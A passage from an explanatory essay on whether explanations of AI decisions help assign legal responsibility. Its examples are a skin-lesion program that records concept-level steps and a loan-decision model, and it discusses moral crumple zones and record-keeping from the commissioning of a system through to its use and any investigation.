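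This reply works well when the doctor has other evidence, but less well when the AI's conclusion conflicts with hers and she has to decide which is wrong. She can use the program's track record to see how often it is right, but the record may not show whether this patient is one of the exceptions.

### Tracing fault or passing it on

Suppose a skin-lesion program is a concept bottleneck model that records its intermediate steps, and a patient sues over a missed melanoma. The record might show that the program failed to detect an irregular border plainly visible in the photograph, that it detected the border but gave it too little weight, or that the dermatologist switched off a feature the program had detected correctly. The first two point to a fault in the program, and the third points to the dermatologist. A court that had only the program's final answer could not tell which of these had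 happened.

A record of one decision would not settle every question about liability. It can show where that decision went wrong, while tests of the program can show whether its maker should have known that such mistakes were likely. Blackman and Veerapen quote an argument that courts will need explanations to work out whether an AI was defective and who should pay. They also quote a reply that expert witnesses would be better served by the program's training data, test results and regulatory approvals, and might run their own tests.

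The record also has to be accurate. Leakage can make a concept's name misleading, and a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. A court that trusted such reasoning could blame a doctor for missing a sign that the model never used, or clear a developer whose model relied on something the reasoning left out. Experts could check by changing the input and rerunning the same version of the program, but only if the company has kept that version.

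Even an accurate record can shift responsibility to the person who could have read it. If the screen showed "irregular border: no" beside a photograph of an irregular border, the patient's lawyer will ask why the dermatologist didn't notice. The question may be fair, but participants in the sparrow and email experiments left most of the model's concept errors uncorrected. A court that assumes people will catch visible mistakes would hold users to a standard most do not meet.

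The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. In the 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues warn that companies could deliberately use explanations to put people in this position, because developers choose what an explanation shows and who sees it.

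People could also be blamed for the decisions an AI makes about them. Some explanations show a rejected applicant what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income or two more years of experience. This can be useful, but it may suggest that the applicant controlled the result, even if they could not have met the condition. Lima and colleagues' later experiments did not test this concern, because they did not measure how much blame participants thought Taylor deserved for being rejected. An explanation may also seem to help applicants prove discrimination, but they may still bear the burden of proof against a company that knows far more about the system.

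Lima and colleagues recommend models that are interpretable from the start over explanations added afterwards, because developers then have to make the model understandable while they build it. They also want companies to keep records from the decision to commission a system through to its use and any investigation. These records would show who chose the training data, who approved the tests and who decided that a human check would be enough, making it harder to blame only the last person who saw the system's output.

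How much responsibility a person using an AI's output should bear depends on what they could realistically have done. A dermatologist who has ten minutes, six features on the screen and the power to overrule the program can fairly be held responsible for missing an obvious mistake. It would be unfair to hold a loan officer responsible for the same kind of miss if they have two minutes per applicant and need a manager's permission to depart from the model's answer, even if the reasons for that answer are clearly shown.
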